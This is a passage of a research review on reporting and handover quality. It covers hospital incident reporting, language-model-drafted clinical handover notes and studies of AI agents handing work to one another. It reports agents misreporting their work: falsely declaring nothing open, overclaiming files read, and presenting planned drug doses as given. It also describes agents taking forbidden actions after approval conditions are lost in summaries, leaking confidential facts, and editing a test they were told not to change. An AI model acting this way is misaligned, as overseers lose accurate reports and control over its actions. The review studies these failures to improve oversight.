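One objection is that protection weakens accountability. Danish journalists can't obtain the reports and must rely on the regulator's anonymised summaries. The regulator can reply that people filed few reports when they expected to see them in the press. That is a good answer for near misses, and the Danish system defines its reports as covering occurrences that did not lead to an accident, but it is weaker when someone has been hurt. According to TechTarget, hospitals told patients about only around a third of the harm events in the 2025 study, so a hospital can encourage frank internal reports and still leave the injured person uninformed.

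An organization that receives more reports also needs more people to read them. Denmark received about ten reports a day, and a specialist read each one. American hospitals had far fewer reports but did less with them. They investigated 17 of the 48 captured events from 2018 for which inspectors had enough information, and 11 of those investigations led to improvements. Investigating every expected side effect would be wasteful, but staff who never see a result have little reason to keep reporting. Laursen's *How to set up a reporting system* lists feedback to the reporter and visible corrective action among the conditions that ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, sets for a reporting culture.

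Finally, the number of reports is poor evidence of how accurate or complete they are. Reports of private aircraft straying onto Danish runways rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, after a safety campaign, and then fell to 9 by 2006. Christensen presents this as gradual improvement, but reports would also have fallen if pilots had grown tired of making them. A full account and one that says only "You received more insulin than you needed" also add equally to the count. To estimate what share of events people report, someone has to find the events independently, as the American inspectors did with medical records, and then check which of them had a report.

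## How good are the handovers that language models write for people?

Some hospitals now have a language model draft the handover note, which a doctor or nurse checks before passing it on. The model usually writes from the patient's electronic record. It can include a blood result that a tired doctor would have forgotten, but it has no access to anything that staff noticed or decided and didn't write down.

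*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test at a New York hospital where emergency doctors had to write a handover note for each patient they admitted to a ward. The researchers trained Llama-2, an open language model, on the records and notes of 1,500 patients. A program copied test results and drug orders into each new note, and the model wrote the narrative parts, such as the history and the immediate plan. Three emergency doctors then rated the generated note and the doctor's original note for each of 50 other patients.

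| Measure | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of incorrect content | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Ratings that found a significant risk from missing information | 8.7% | 0% |
| Ratings that found a significant risk from faulty logic | 7.3% | 0% |
| Completeness (1 to 5) | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Correctness (1 to 5) | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness (1 to 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |

The two risk percentages are shares of 150 ratings (three doctors each rated 50 notes), and they apply only if nobody corrects the note before the ward uses it. Invented facts were rare, and the doctors thought they posed little risk. The three doctors had helped to design the system and edit its training notes, so they probably weren't biased against it.

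Automated scores, by contrast, were higher for the model's notes. On a measure of consistency with the source records, the model's notes scored 0.691 and the doctors' notes 0.456. Hartman and colleagues explain that doctors use shorthand and add things they know that aren't in the record, both of which lower such scores. A statement the record doesn't support can still be true, and it may be the most useful part of the handover.

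Genes, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Summaries to Facilitate Emergency Department Handoff*, had GPT-4 write summaries in the I-PASS format for 50 emergency patients. Clinicians on shift gave the summaries a median of 4 out of 5 for quality and usefulness, and had safety concerns about 6% of them. They noted missing essentials, such as drugs and test results, six times and disagreed with the model's description of the patient's stability, vital signs or tests eight times. But these clinicians were the ones handing patients over, and the Chicago interns, who were also senders, rated their handovers highly even when much of the information hadn't got across.

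### Omissions, inventions and plans reported as events

*OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) reports that omissions are now the most common failure in model-written summaries of patients' records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on summaries from a tool built into patient-record software. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented information. In one case of invented information, the summary described a moderately narrowed heart valve as severely narrowed.

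*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a much larger count by Asgari and colleagues, in which clinicians checked 12,999 sentences from model-written clinical notes. The researchers found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%, and judged that 44% of the inventions could affect a patient's diagnosis or treatment. These were not handover notes, and neither rate comes with a human figure for comparison.

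For reports of deviations, the most worrying errors are those that present a planned action as one that happened. *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer* examined summaries of calls between doctors arranging to transfer patients with heart attacks. Several times, a doctor said that a drug was being considered or was ready to give, and the summary recorded it as given. Two of the 31 summaries also put events in the wrong order.

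*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* lists similar errors in summaries by GPT models. One summary reported that a patient had received paracetamol that a doctor had ordered but nobody had given, which hid a deviation from the order. Two others gave an interim plan as the final one. The summaries also contained invented text in 15 places where privacy redaction had left gaps, an error that is partly an artefact of the test data.

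A model can also invent the reason for a change. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated records from family doctors, one summary attributed a higher dose of a diabetes drug to worsening control of the disease. The dose actually went up because the patient had tolerated the lower one, and nobody had yet repeated the blood test. The false reason is medically plausible, so a reader would have little cause to check it. These individual cases don't show how often such errors occur.

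### Comparisons with doctors' own summaries

Hartman's result is old and came from a small model, so it's a poor guide to what newer models can do. *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues, 2026) compared one-sentence summaries by GPT-4o, which is no longer new either, with those that emergency doctors had written for the same 99 visits. Other emergency doctors rated each pair without knowing which summary the model had written. The model's summaries scored higher for accuracy (4.18 compared with 3.40), completeness (3.69 and 3.25) and usefulness (3.88 and 3.21).

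The raters' overall preferences were less decisive. They chose the model's summary in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38, a difference that could be due to chance. They judged accuracy only against the notes the model had received, so a doctor who included something learned by talking to the patient may have lost marks for it, much as the New York doctors did on the automated scores. A one-sentence summary also has little room for unfinished tasks or contingency plans.

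Hospitals use discharge summaries to hand patients over to whoever looks after them next. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* found that summaries by doctors and a language model were of similar overall quality across 100 hospital stays, but the model's were more likely to contain errors. On a harm scale from 0 to 7, the model's summaries averaged 0.84 and the doctors' averaged 0.36, both low scores. Healthcare Innovation reports that the model's summaries were also more concise but less comprehensive. It adds that individual errors were about equally harmful in both, so the model's higher harm score seems to come from having more errors.

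Models have done worse at documenting consultations. In a test with five clinical cases, AI scribes, which write up visits between doctors and patients, scored below people in all ten areas of quality, according to HealthDay's *Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes*. Note quality evidently depends on the task as well as the model, so a model's good score on short summaries isn't a reason to trust its handovers.

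### What a mandatory check adds

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that three hospitals in Taiwan introduced in October 2024. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro drafts each section from the matching records, and a nurse must review the draft and click "Confirm". The instructions tell the model to use only the data supplied and, in several sections, to write a line such as "No surgical records available" if there is nothing to report, which avoids the ambiguity of a blank section.

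Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. These percentages count a corrected false claim, an added warning and a reworded sentence in the same way, so they aren't error rates. Nurses may also have left a draft unchanged because it was perfect or because they hadn't read it. For one hospital, the paper lists the same number of changed drafts in October as in November for each of the three shifts, although the number of handovers differed. Some of these figures were probably copied by mistake.

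The average time to complete a handover note fell from 3.5–4.3 minutes in the month before the change to 1.2–2.5 minutes afterwards. Chen and colleagues split the later times into the model's drafting time and the nurse's review time. But the drafting time is 15% of the review time in every row they list, allowing for rounding. Separate measurements wouldn't produce such a constant ratio, so the split is probably an estimate. We know only that nurses' average checking time was less than the total.

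The system also changed who writes the recommendations, which the model now drafts from the records. Nurses used to type them into a blank field, where they could easily add a concern that wasn't in the records. Now they have to notice that the concern is missing from a draft that looks complete.

Doctors who check a model's draft can remove information as well as add it. JUCM, an urgent-care journal, reports on a South Korean study in which six emergency doctors prepared discharge notes for 50 cases. The notes they wrote without the model scored 4.03 out of 5 for completeness, the model's raw drafts 4.34, and the drafts they had edited 4.23. The edited drafts were also more correct than the notes written without the model, so the doctors did better with a draft. Some of the cuts may have been sensible, since a complete note can contain things the next doctor doesn't need.

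Omissions are still a problem with newer models. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week pilot at Stanford in which 11 hospital doctors worked with discharge summaries drafted by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The doctors used the generated text in 57% of 384 discharges, and missing details remained the main concern, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

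Lin and colleagues have built a program to catch omissions before a clinician sees the draft. They trained it on summaries written before language models were in wide use, to recognise which sentences in the notes clinicians tended to include. It flags any such sentences missing from the draft. This could catch a missing diagnosis, but it may miss an unusual deviation that past summaries rarely mentioned, and it can't flag a deviation that isn't in the notes.

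Models can also check people's handovers. In *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts*, GPT-5.2 scored 0.85 at detecting whether 203 invented handovers contained particular pieces of information. A score of 1 would mean no misses and no false detections.

A randomised trial with a planned 90 participants may provide better evidence on drafting. Some hospital doctors in the trial get a model's draft of the handover they write at the end of a run of shifts. But Syfrah's copy of the registration summary lists exhaustion and time spent writing as outcomes, so the trial may not show whether the drafts improve the handovers.

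### Merging a worker's account with the system record

Bishop and colleagues tried to combine what a system records with what only the worker knows. Thirteen students played a game set on a map like a hospital floor, where each of five patients needed an item from a storeroom and then messages carried to and from other characters. The students played for ten minutes, interrupted by a two-minute memory game, and then had five minutes to write a report for someone who had never seen the game. Nobody could finish, so every patient still needed something.

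The software logged which rooms the player entered and which items they picked up, but not what the characters said. The researchers converted the log and the player's report into facts of a few fixed types, such as "Lily is in Room 1" or "Lily needs medicine". Their program compared the two sets, marked each fact as confirmed, found in only one source, or disputed, and recorded its source. It also deleted outdated facts, such as "Lily needs medicine" once the log showed that she had received it. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, then wrote a report from the remaining facts.

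To score a report, Bishop and colleagues estimated how much searching it would save the next player. For each patient, that player would need to know where the patient was, what the patient needed, and where to get it. A correct, exact answer earned the full cost of finding it out from scratch. A vague but correct location earned part of the cost:

credit = full search cost × (1 − rooms that fit the description ÷ rooms to search)

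A report that narrowed a patient's location from five possible rooms to two would earn credit for 60% of the search effort. Each false statement added the search effort for a fact of its type to a separate misinformation total.

The players' own reports had a median utility of 159, compared with 549 for the merged reports. Median misinformation fell from 136 to 46. When GPT-4.1-mini summarised the log and the player's report directly, without the typed facts, utility did not differ significantly from that of the merged reports, but misinformation rose to 180. The summaries repeated the players' mistakes and added claims found in neither source.

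Reports based on the log alone had a median misinformation of zero but were significantly less useful than merged ones. Most of the errors in the merged reports came from players who had misremembered something that the log couldn't contradict. The program recorded which facts came only from the player, but the finished report didn't label them. Readers therefore lost the main benefit one would expect from that record, which is being able to tell a confirmed fact from one person's recollection.

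The advantage of the typed facts over a direct summary also depended on the model. When the researchers repeated both methods with a newer reasoning model, GPT-5.6-terra, the direct summary did as well as the typed facts. They scored each method by adding the searching left to do to three times the misinformation, so lower is better. The median score was 203 for the direct summary and 233 for the typed facts, compared with 370 for the typed facts with GPT-4.1-mini. The paper's discussion still describes the effect of a newer model on misinformation as untested, which seems inconsistent with this result.

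Bishop and colleagues argue that the structure is still useful because people can inspect the facts and conflicts behind a report. That argument is reasonable for high-risk work, but it concerns auditing, which their scores didn't measure.

The gap between 159 and 549 probably overstates how much better the merged reports were, because the scoring gave no credit for strategy. On average, 35% of the clauses in players' reports contained strategic knowledge (the range was 0% to 66%), such as advice to focus on one patient at a time or warnings about the map. The log contained none of this, and the merging process mostly discarded it. The novelty of the game may have led players to give more advice than an experienced nurse would. The log also omitted conversations by design, which made the players' reports more necessary than they would be in a workplace with fuller records. Unlike most hospital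 records, the log was always correct.

The study had only 13 task states, so it can show large differences between methods but not small ones. Its utility scores are estimates because nobody resumed the games.

The merging process could also leave out deviations. It kept the current state of the task and dropped what later events had replaced, and the instructions for the shorter, more efficient reports told the model to leave out completed actions. That suits a player who wants to know what to do next. In the payment example, though, the edited test is a completed action, and the current state is that the test passes. A report built this way could describe the software's state accurately and still omit the edit that the developer had forbidden.

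## What is lost when one AI agent hands work to another?

An agent's report may go to another agent instead of a person. The second agent then continues the work, often with no other account of what the first one did.

AI agents hand over work partly because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long task outgrows the window, the system either starts a fresh session or replaces the earlier part of the record with a summary, which developers call compaction. Some systems divide a job between roles, so that one agent reviews a request and another carries it out. A developer may also switch partway through to a stronger model when a cheap one does poorly, or to a cheaper one once the hard part seems finished.

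### Notes for the next session

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares an AI agent's work on a long task to a software project staffed by engineers on shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic's engineers wanted Claude, the company's AI model, to build web applications over many sessions. Sometimes Claude tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature, without leaving notes. In the next session, it had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the application to work again. Later in a project, Claude would start a new session, see that some features existed and declare the whole job done.

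Anthropic therefore had the first session create a progress file, an initial Git commit and a list of required features. When the task was to build a copy of the claude.ai website, the list had more than 200 entries, all marked "failing" at the start. Each later session makes limited progress and updates the notes, so the next one can catch up from the progress file and the Git history. Marking every feature as failing at first also helps prevent a session from declaring the job done too early, because unstarted features are still listed as failing.

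In *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, Anthropic researcher Mishra-Sharma (2026) advises recording failed approaches and why they failed, because later sessions will otherwise try them again. His sample entry gives a method for solving some equations, the reason it didn't work, and the method that replaced it. He also has the agent commit its code after every meaningful unit of work.

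These notes are easier to change than a signed shift log. In Mishra-Sharma's set-up, the agent can edit its own instruction file. According to Anthropic's *Memory tool*, Claude can also update and delete the files where it stores information between conversations. If an agent revises the plan to match what it did, a later comparison of the two won't show the deviation. Git would still have the original plan if someone had committed it, but a reader would need a reason to look there.

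Anthropic's advice comes from its engineers' experience, not from controlled tests, and VentureBeat points out that the demonstration covered only web development. Some of the advice also soon became outdated. In a later post, Anthropic says that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as it approached its perceived context limit, so the engineers started fresh sessions with a structured handover. Claude Opus 4.5 mostly didn't have the problem, so they dropped the fresh sessions and relied on compaction. With compaction, the agent still continues from a summary, so information can be lost.

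### Conditions that no longer stop the work

Five studies from 2026 tested what happens when one agent takes over from another. In all five, the researchers set up the handovers themselves rather than following agents at work in a real organisation.

Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes of the experiment in which a missing security approval became a formality, using versions of MiniMax-M2.7, Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4-mini. In every episode, a reviewing agent with the full record correctly identified an unmet condition. A model then wrote a handover note, and a separate model call chose an action after reading the note but not the full policy. The researchers varied how the note was written, for example by having the model shorten it or fit it into an existing plan.

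| How the note treated the condition | Notes that weakened or lost it | Runs with a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Carried it forward unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Left the approval to the next role | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Summarised it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Summarised it but kept a fixed set of fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |

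Leaving the approval to the next role led to forbidden actions most often. In one example, the reviewer's finding became a duty for whoever acted next. The text still mentioned the approval, but no particular person had to obtain it, and an old memory note seemed to supply the authorisation. Something similar may have happened with Boeing's door plug, where each worker could have assumed that someone else had written the removal record.

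Summarising can also change what an approval appears to cover. In another example, the approval of a request ticket did not extend to copies. The summary left out this restriction, so a copy appeared to be approved too.

The 97.2% is weaker evidence about repeated handovers than it seems, because one model wrote the whole chain of summaries in a single response instead of separate agents passing the note along. The measure also counts a note as weakened if it drops an important detail, such as what the receiver may do instead, even when the order to stop survives. In a separate comparison, a light summary weakened 25% of notes and an ordinary two-stage summary weakened all of them. But the two also differed in wording and layout, so we can't tell how much of the loss came from the extra stage.

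Results also varied a lot between models. In runs with GPT-5.4-mini, 22.7% of notes weakened the condition, but the agent never took a forbidden action. With DeepSeek V4 Pro in its reasoning mode, 64.8% of notes weakened it, and the agent took a forbidden action in 58.3% of runs. The percentages of notes include those that carried the condition forward unchanged, so they understate how often each model weakened a condition when it rewrote one.

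Sun and colleagues tested whether a better note would fix the problem by giving a receiving agent 64 stored notes, nearly all of them damaged, and running each one twice. The agent chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The researchers then restored all four elements of the condition: the stop label, the open requirement, the person who could resolve it and what the agent was allowed to do meanwhile. Forbidden actions fell to 0%, and the agent recognised that something was blocking the work in 99.2% of runs, up from 6.2%. Forbidden actions stayed at 0% when the researchers left out any one of the last three elements. When they left out the stop label, the agent chose a forbidden action in 7.0% of runs, even though the note still listed that action as forbidden.

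This result shows that the receiving agents could follow a clear condition, but not that agents will write one, because the researchers took the missing facts from the original record. The receivers also had instructions to treat an explicit stop as binding, so the 0% partly measures how well they followed those instructions.

### Facts that survive without their limits

A handover can also pass on a fact but omit the limits on its use. Suppose a scheduling agent knows that someone can't attend a meeting because of an appointment with an immigration lawyer. The next agent needs to know that the time is taken, but the meeting's coordinator shouldn't learn why.

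Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios of this kind for *Facts Without Rules* and tested them mainly on GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B, with some repeats on Qwen3-32B. One model read a conversation and wrote a handover note, and another scored how well the note preserved each fact and limit. An item scored 1 if intact, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if absent.

Limits scored about 0.80 in free-text notes with no length cap and about 0.57 in those capped at 25 words, while the score for facts stayed close to 1. Individual models' scores for limits were higher without a cap, at 0.88 to 0.95, probably because they also cover notes written from templates or with instructions to preserve the limits. With the 25-word cap, these scores fell to between 0.56 and 0.69. At that length, 25% to 39% of the limits disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the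 facts did.

A 25-word cap is severe, and GPT-5-mini still scored 0.92 for limits at 40 words. The scenarios also made the facts necessary for the next task, which favoured keeping them when space was short. Wang and colleagues also tested whether models drop limits because they treat them as background. Relabelling the limits as instructions moved the score by only about 0.07 in either direction, so the cause remains unclear.

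Some of the limits in this study were expressions of doubt, such as "not confirmed", and the developer in the payment example depends on one. If an agent shortens "Set the time limit to 30 seconds, which is a guess" to "Set the time limit to 30 seconds", the next agent will treat the figure as settled.

When a limit survived the handover, its effect depended on its wording. In matched tests of 48 runs each, GPT-5-mini revealed the private fact in 44 runs when the note contained no limit, 35 when it contained only "use discretion", 6 when it contained a polite request to consider not disclosing the fact, and 2 when it contained an explicit statement that the fact was confidential. The other models showed the same sharp drop between the vague phrase and the polite request. These counts cover exact matches and known alternative phrases. A broader check that included paraphrases found more leaks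 but the same drop. The receiver seems to need a specific indication of what not to do, rather than a general appeal to its judgement.

Wang and colleagues also tried attaching to each fact a label listing the people allowed to see it. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1-32B then leaked nothing in 48 runs each. But the researchers had filled in the labels correctly themselves, and when they reversed the entries, the models leaked in 44 and 38 runs respectively. A system that had to extract the labels from a conversation would make some mistakes. With 5% of the labels wrong, the models leaked in two and three runs.

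Some leaks happen without a handover, though. When a single agent read the whole conversation, including every limit, GPT-5-mini still leaked in 20 of 48 runs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in 11. With a handover note that stated the limit explicitly, GPT-5-mini leaked in only two runs and DeepSeek-R1-32B in one.

### How a good outcome can hide a damaged handover

Judging a handover by whether the work turned out well, as people often do, can mislead. Sun and colleagues left the damaged notes as they were and instructed the receiving agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the notes still failed to convey the condition properly. The check protected only that decision, so another agent that read the same note without the instruction would be as likely as before to go wrong.

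Luck can also hide the damage. Repeated summarising weakened the condition in 70 of the 72 notes, but only 23 runs ended in a forbidden action, so at least 47 runs ended acceptably despite a damaged note. Piper Alpha's night crew would also have finished their shift safely, with the same incomplete handover, if pump B had kept running.

In the study of private facts, Wang and colleagues passed notes through three agents in a row, each of which saw only what the previous one had produced. When the agents recalled only part of the earlier notes, the score for limits fell by 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first and third notes. Leaks didn't rise steadily, however, because later notes sometimes lost the private fact along with its limit, which made the outcome look better. When the agents received the earlier notes in full, the decline was small enough to be due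 to chance.

Someone has to compare the note with the original record, as the researchers did, to find this kind of damage. Otherwise, it may go unnoticed until a later agent acts without the missing information.

### Full history, recent transcript, summary or structured notes

If summaries lose so much, the simplest remedy would be to pass on everything. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (Li, Maeda and colleagues, 2026) compared this with shorter formats on 739 invented tasks. In one, an agent had already updated the address on a customer's order, and the receiver only had to report the result. GPT-5 did the first part of each task, and GPT-4.1 wrote the summaries and the structured notes, which listed facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The shorter formats were about equal in length.

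GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9% of the tasks when it received the full history, 52.1% with structured notes, 44.7% with the most recent part of the transcript, and 42.8% with a prose summary. The researchers had to cut some of the summaries short, which made the comparison slightly unfair to them. On the 429 tasks free of both this problem and a second one, structured notes still led by about three points on a 100-point scale of requirements met.

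The advantage of structured notes over recent transcripts is less certain when other models receive the work. Li, Maeda and colleagues also tested Kimi K2, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen 3.5 Plus and DeepSeek V3.2. These five models and GPT-5.4 all completed more tasks with structured notes, by 7 to 12 percentage points. When the researchers also required one field of the answer to match the order's status, GPT-5.4's gain barely changed, but the other five did worse with structured notes than with recent transcripts, by 4 to 10 points. Only Qwen's drop was clearly larger than chance, so the reversal suggests that the gain depends on what the researchers chose to score.

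Structured notes preserved information from early in the work much better than recent transcripts did. On a separate set of 300 coding tasks, the researchers checked which relevant files the first agent had come across before the handover. On average, structured notes retained 93.0% of those file paths and recent transcripts retained 12.6%. A receiver who gets only the latest messages is therefore unlikely to learn that an agent edited a forbidden test early in a long session.

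A complete record doesn't guarantee that the receiver will use it properly. In 19 tasks, both kinds of note recorded that the address update was finished. Receivers with structured notes repeated the update in two of 114 attempts, and those with recent transcripts never did. That is rare, but repeating a payment would be more serious than repeating an address change. GPT-5.4 met every requirement on 57.9% of tasks when it had the full history and on 85.3% when the researchers gave it the current state directly, which suggests that working out that state was hard for it.

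Full histories did less well in a large study of coding agents, *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026). The agents tried to fix real faults from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported on GitHub. Partway through, the researchers switched between a cheaper and a stronger model, pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The receiving model always kept the files the first model had edited, but the researchers varied what else it received. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points. It covers only tasks the first model hadn't finished by the switch, so a model's score on its own differs between columns.

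| What the receiver got | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| Summary by the receiver | 69.6 | 68.8 | 63.7 | 80.4 |
| Edited files only | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
| *No switch: first model alone* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |
| *No switch: second model alone* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |

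When a weaker model handed over to a stronger one, the full history gave the worst results of the four formats and the edited files alone gave the best, perhaps because the weaker model's mistakes distracted the stronger one. When a stronger model handed over to a weaker one, removing the history gave the worst results, so the history seems to guide the weaker model. With the Claude models, throwing away Haiku's work and starting again with Opus solved more tasks than having Opus continue from the full history, and it cost less ($0.90 per task compared with $1.61).

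Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBaton*, found a similar pattern with other models. They paired a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, with GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 on two sets of tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.1 for command-line work and DeepSWE for long software jobs. The receiving agent either had the whole history in its context or got a log file it could search when needed.

When Qwen handed over to a stronger model, the stronger model did at least as well with the log file as with the full history in 11 of 12 comparisons. For example, when Kimi K3 took over late in the DeepSWE tasks, it solved 50.4% with the log and 37.2% with the history in its context. When Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 handed over to Qwen, Qwen did better with the full history in seven of eight comparisons and equally well in the other. When GPT-5.6 Sol handed over to Qwen, however, Qwen usually did better with the log. The researchers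 suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol's history is less useful to the receiver because it doesn't include the model's full reasoning, but they didn't test this.

The studies' results differ most on the full history, which was the best format for every receiver in the invented tasks but often a poor one in the coding tasks. The difference may come from what the histories contained. In many of the invented tasks, the receiver must respect settled choices and completed actions, which a summary can leave out. A weaker model's coding history also contains wrong guesses and abandoned attempts. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

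The coding results need particular caution when applied to reports of deviations, because the researchers scored whether the final software worked. A receiver given only the edited files might finish the payment upgrade without learning that the first agent had changed a forbidden test, and this would count as a success in the coding studies. The invented tasks come closer to measuring what the developer needs, since they test whether the receiver reports completed work and keeps to earlier decisions.

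### When to hand over

The timing of a handover also affects how much the receiver needs to know. Li, Jiang and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen failed after an earlier handover but succeeded after a later one. By the later point, the stronger model had usually produced something that ran, learned something from testing it, and narrowed down the remaining work. Even a failed test could help. In one case a file compressor was still broken, but the stronger model had traced the fault to a particular step, and Qwen rebuilt the program from there. HSE similarly advises against carrying maintenance over a shift change, since a job in a confused state takes more explaining.

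The stronger models were poor at choosing when to hand over. They were told what signs to look for and to hand over when they saw them. Kimi K3 never did so in 113 tasks, and GLM-5.3 did so in six. GPT-5.6 Sol handed over every time, but the two models together solved 62.8% of the tasks, compared with 68.1% when GPT-5.6 Sol worked alone.

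## Which of these practices would make an agent's report more reliable?

The table lists seven of the practices from medicine and engineering, with the reporting fault each one addresses, the evidence that it works for people, and an equivalent practice for an agent.

| Practice | Fault it addresses | Evidence from people | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline lodged beforehand | The writer presents a changed plan as the original one | Good for exposing departures, as in the COMPare check of trials; it didn't make researchers declare them | The instruction and the list of required checks, in a file the agent can't edit |
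| Fixed fields with an explicit "none" | Omissions and ambiguous blanks | Moderate: one small refinery experiment, plus I-PASS, which combined headings with much else | A form with fields for departures, skipped work and assumptions |
| Notes made during the work | Forgetting | Weak: mostly rules and accident inquiries | An entry in a progress file when the agent departs from the instruction |
| Independent trace | False claims | Strong for finding false entries, as with door records at nuclear plants | The diff and a command log kept by the surrounding software |
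| Read-back | Misunderstanding | Doctors can learn it, but nobody has isolated its effect on harm | A reader restates the report before the session closes |
| Named owner for each open item | Work that everyone leaves to someone else | Weak: accident reports and company practice | The name of the person who must decide |
| Protection for candid reporters | Concealment | Fair evidence that people report more, though Denmark changed several rules at once | A reward for accurate reporting that doesn't depend on the task's success |

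### A baseline and notes made along the way

A log lists what an agent did, so a reader can spot the skipped check in the payment example only if someone wrote down beforehand that the agent had to run it. The developer therefore needs to save a list of the required checks with her instruction.

The agent's own plan is a poor substitute. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined 535 sessions in which the agent wrote both a task list and a prose description of its plans. The two agreed poorly, with an average score of 0.275, where 1 would be a perfect match, so an agent could follow one and depart from the other. Agents typically wrote the task list early, in the user's terms, and the prose later, after reading the code.

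A baseline also covers only what the developer thought to specify. If the instruction is "Upgrade the library and don't change the tests", the edited test clearly departs from it, but it is unclear whether the agent may choose a time limit by itself.

People make notes during a shift partly because they forget. An agent can recall nearly everything in a session while the record is still in its context window, but it may lose details when a summary replaces the record. A note such as "Edited refund test against instructions, developer to decide" would help most if the agent wrote it before the record was summarized. The note would also record the departure from instructions before the agent wrote its closing message. None of the studies discussed here tested whether such notes make the closing message more candid.

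### Forms that ask for an explicit "none"

The closest test of a required "none" is in Rocchia's *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied* (2026). Rocchia gave 100 invented logs of an agent's work to GPT-5.6 Sol. In each log, the agent made a narrow database query and then a broader one, which the database accepted but never returned results for. The log ended with a question from the user that only the broader query's results could answer.

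In one condition, the model had to answer the user and append a record with a list of findings and a section that either listed unresolved matters or declared that there were none. In the comparison condition, the record contained only the findings. In 29 of the 100 records with the extra section, the model stated that the query hadn't returned. It did so in 5 of the records without that section. A second run gave 30 and 6.

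However, in 71 of the 100 records in the first run and 70 in the second, the model declared that nothing remained open although the query was still pending. A false "none" is worse than a blank because a blank at least leaves the reader in doubt.

The record also contained nothing that the answer had left out. In the second run, 30 records disclosed the gap, but none of them accompanied any of the 70 answers that omitted it. The model wrote the answer and the record in one go, so it may have copied the answer into the record, or the form may have influenced both.

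Adding the sentence "Be honest in your response" had a larger effect than the form. With it, the model mentioned the gap in 91 of 100 answers, compared with 30 with the form and 27 with neither. But in 83 of those 91, it still answered from the old data and added a caveat. A judge model produced these counts. Rocchia agreed with the judge in 46 of 48 sampled cases on whether an answer mentioned the gap, but he confirmed only 11 of 15 cases in which the judge decided that the model had declined to answer for lack of data.

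The wording of a field may matter too. When Rocchia asked the model directly whether any call had left data missing, it answered yes for all 110 logs. This suggests that "Did any command fail to return?" would work better than "What remains open?", but every log had a gap, so a model that always answered yes would have scored just as well.

This result comes from one model, at a low reasoning setting, reporting on work it hadn't done itself. The form with the extra section was also about nine times as long as the other, so the section may not explain the difference. The unflattering result is more credible because Rocchia wrote the software tool that uses the form.

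Xu and colleagues added different kinds of summaries to agents' existing reports, then asked a model questions about facts that a reader couldn't infer. The model recovered 1.7% of these facts with the original reports, 3.1% with an ordinary summary added, 28.1% with a structured one, and 60.2% with one aimed at the kinds of information that earlier readers had most often lacked.

Much of that gain came from the summaries being longer. Ordinary summaries typically had about 1,600 characters, structured ones 3,200 and targeted ones 5,700. A targeted summary held to roughly the ordinary length recovered only 11.0%. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues used the full record of the work to rewrite whole reports at about their original length. Recovery of all kinds of facts improved by about eight points, whether or not the rewriting targeted particular categories. A form may therefore help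 largely by making room for details that a short message leaves out.

None of these tests required an agent to do a task and then fill in a field for departures from its instructions, so it is still unknown whether such a field would lead an agent to report the edited test.

### Checking the report against the trace

Several 2026 studies checked agents' reports against the recorded commands.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files and explain how they had scoped the review. Every set fit in the models' context windows, and the researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received a single line unique to it. Even so, agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%).

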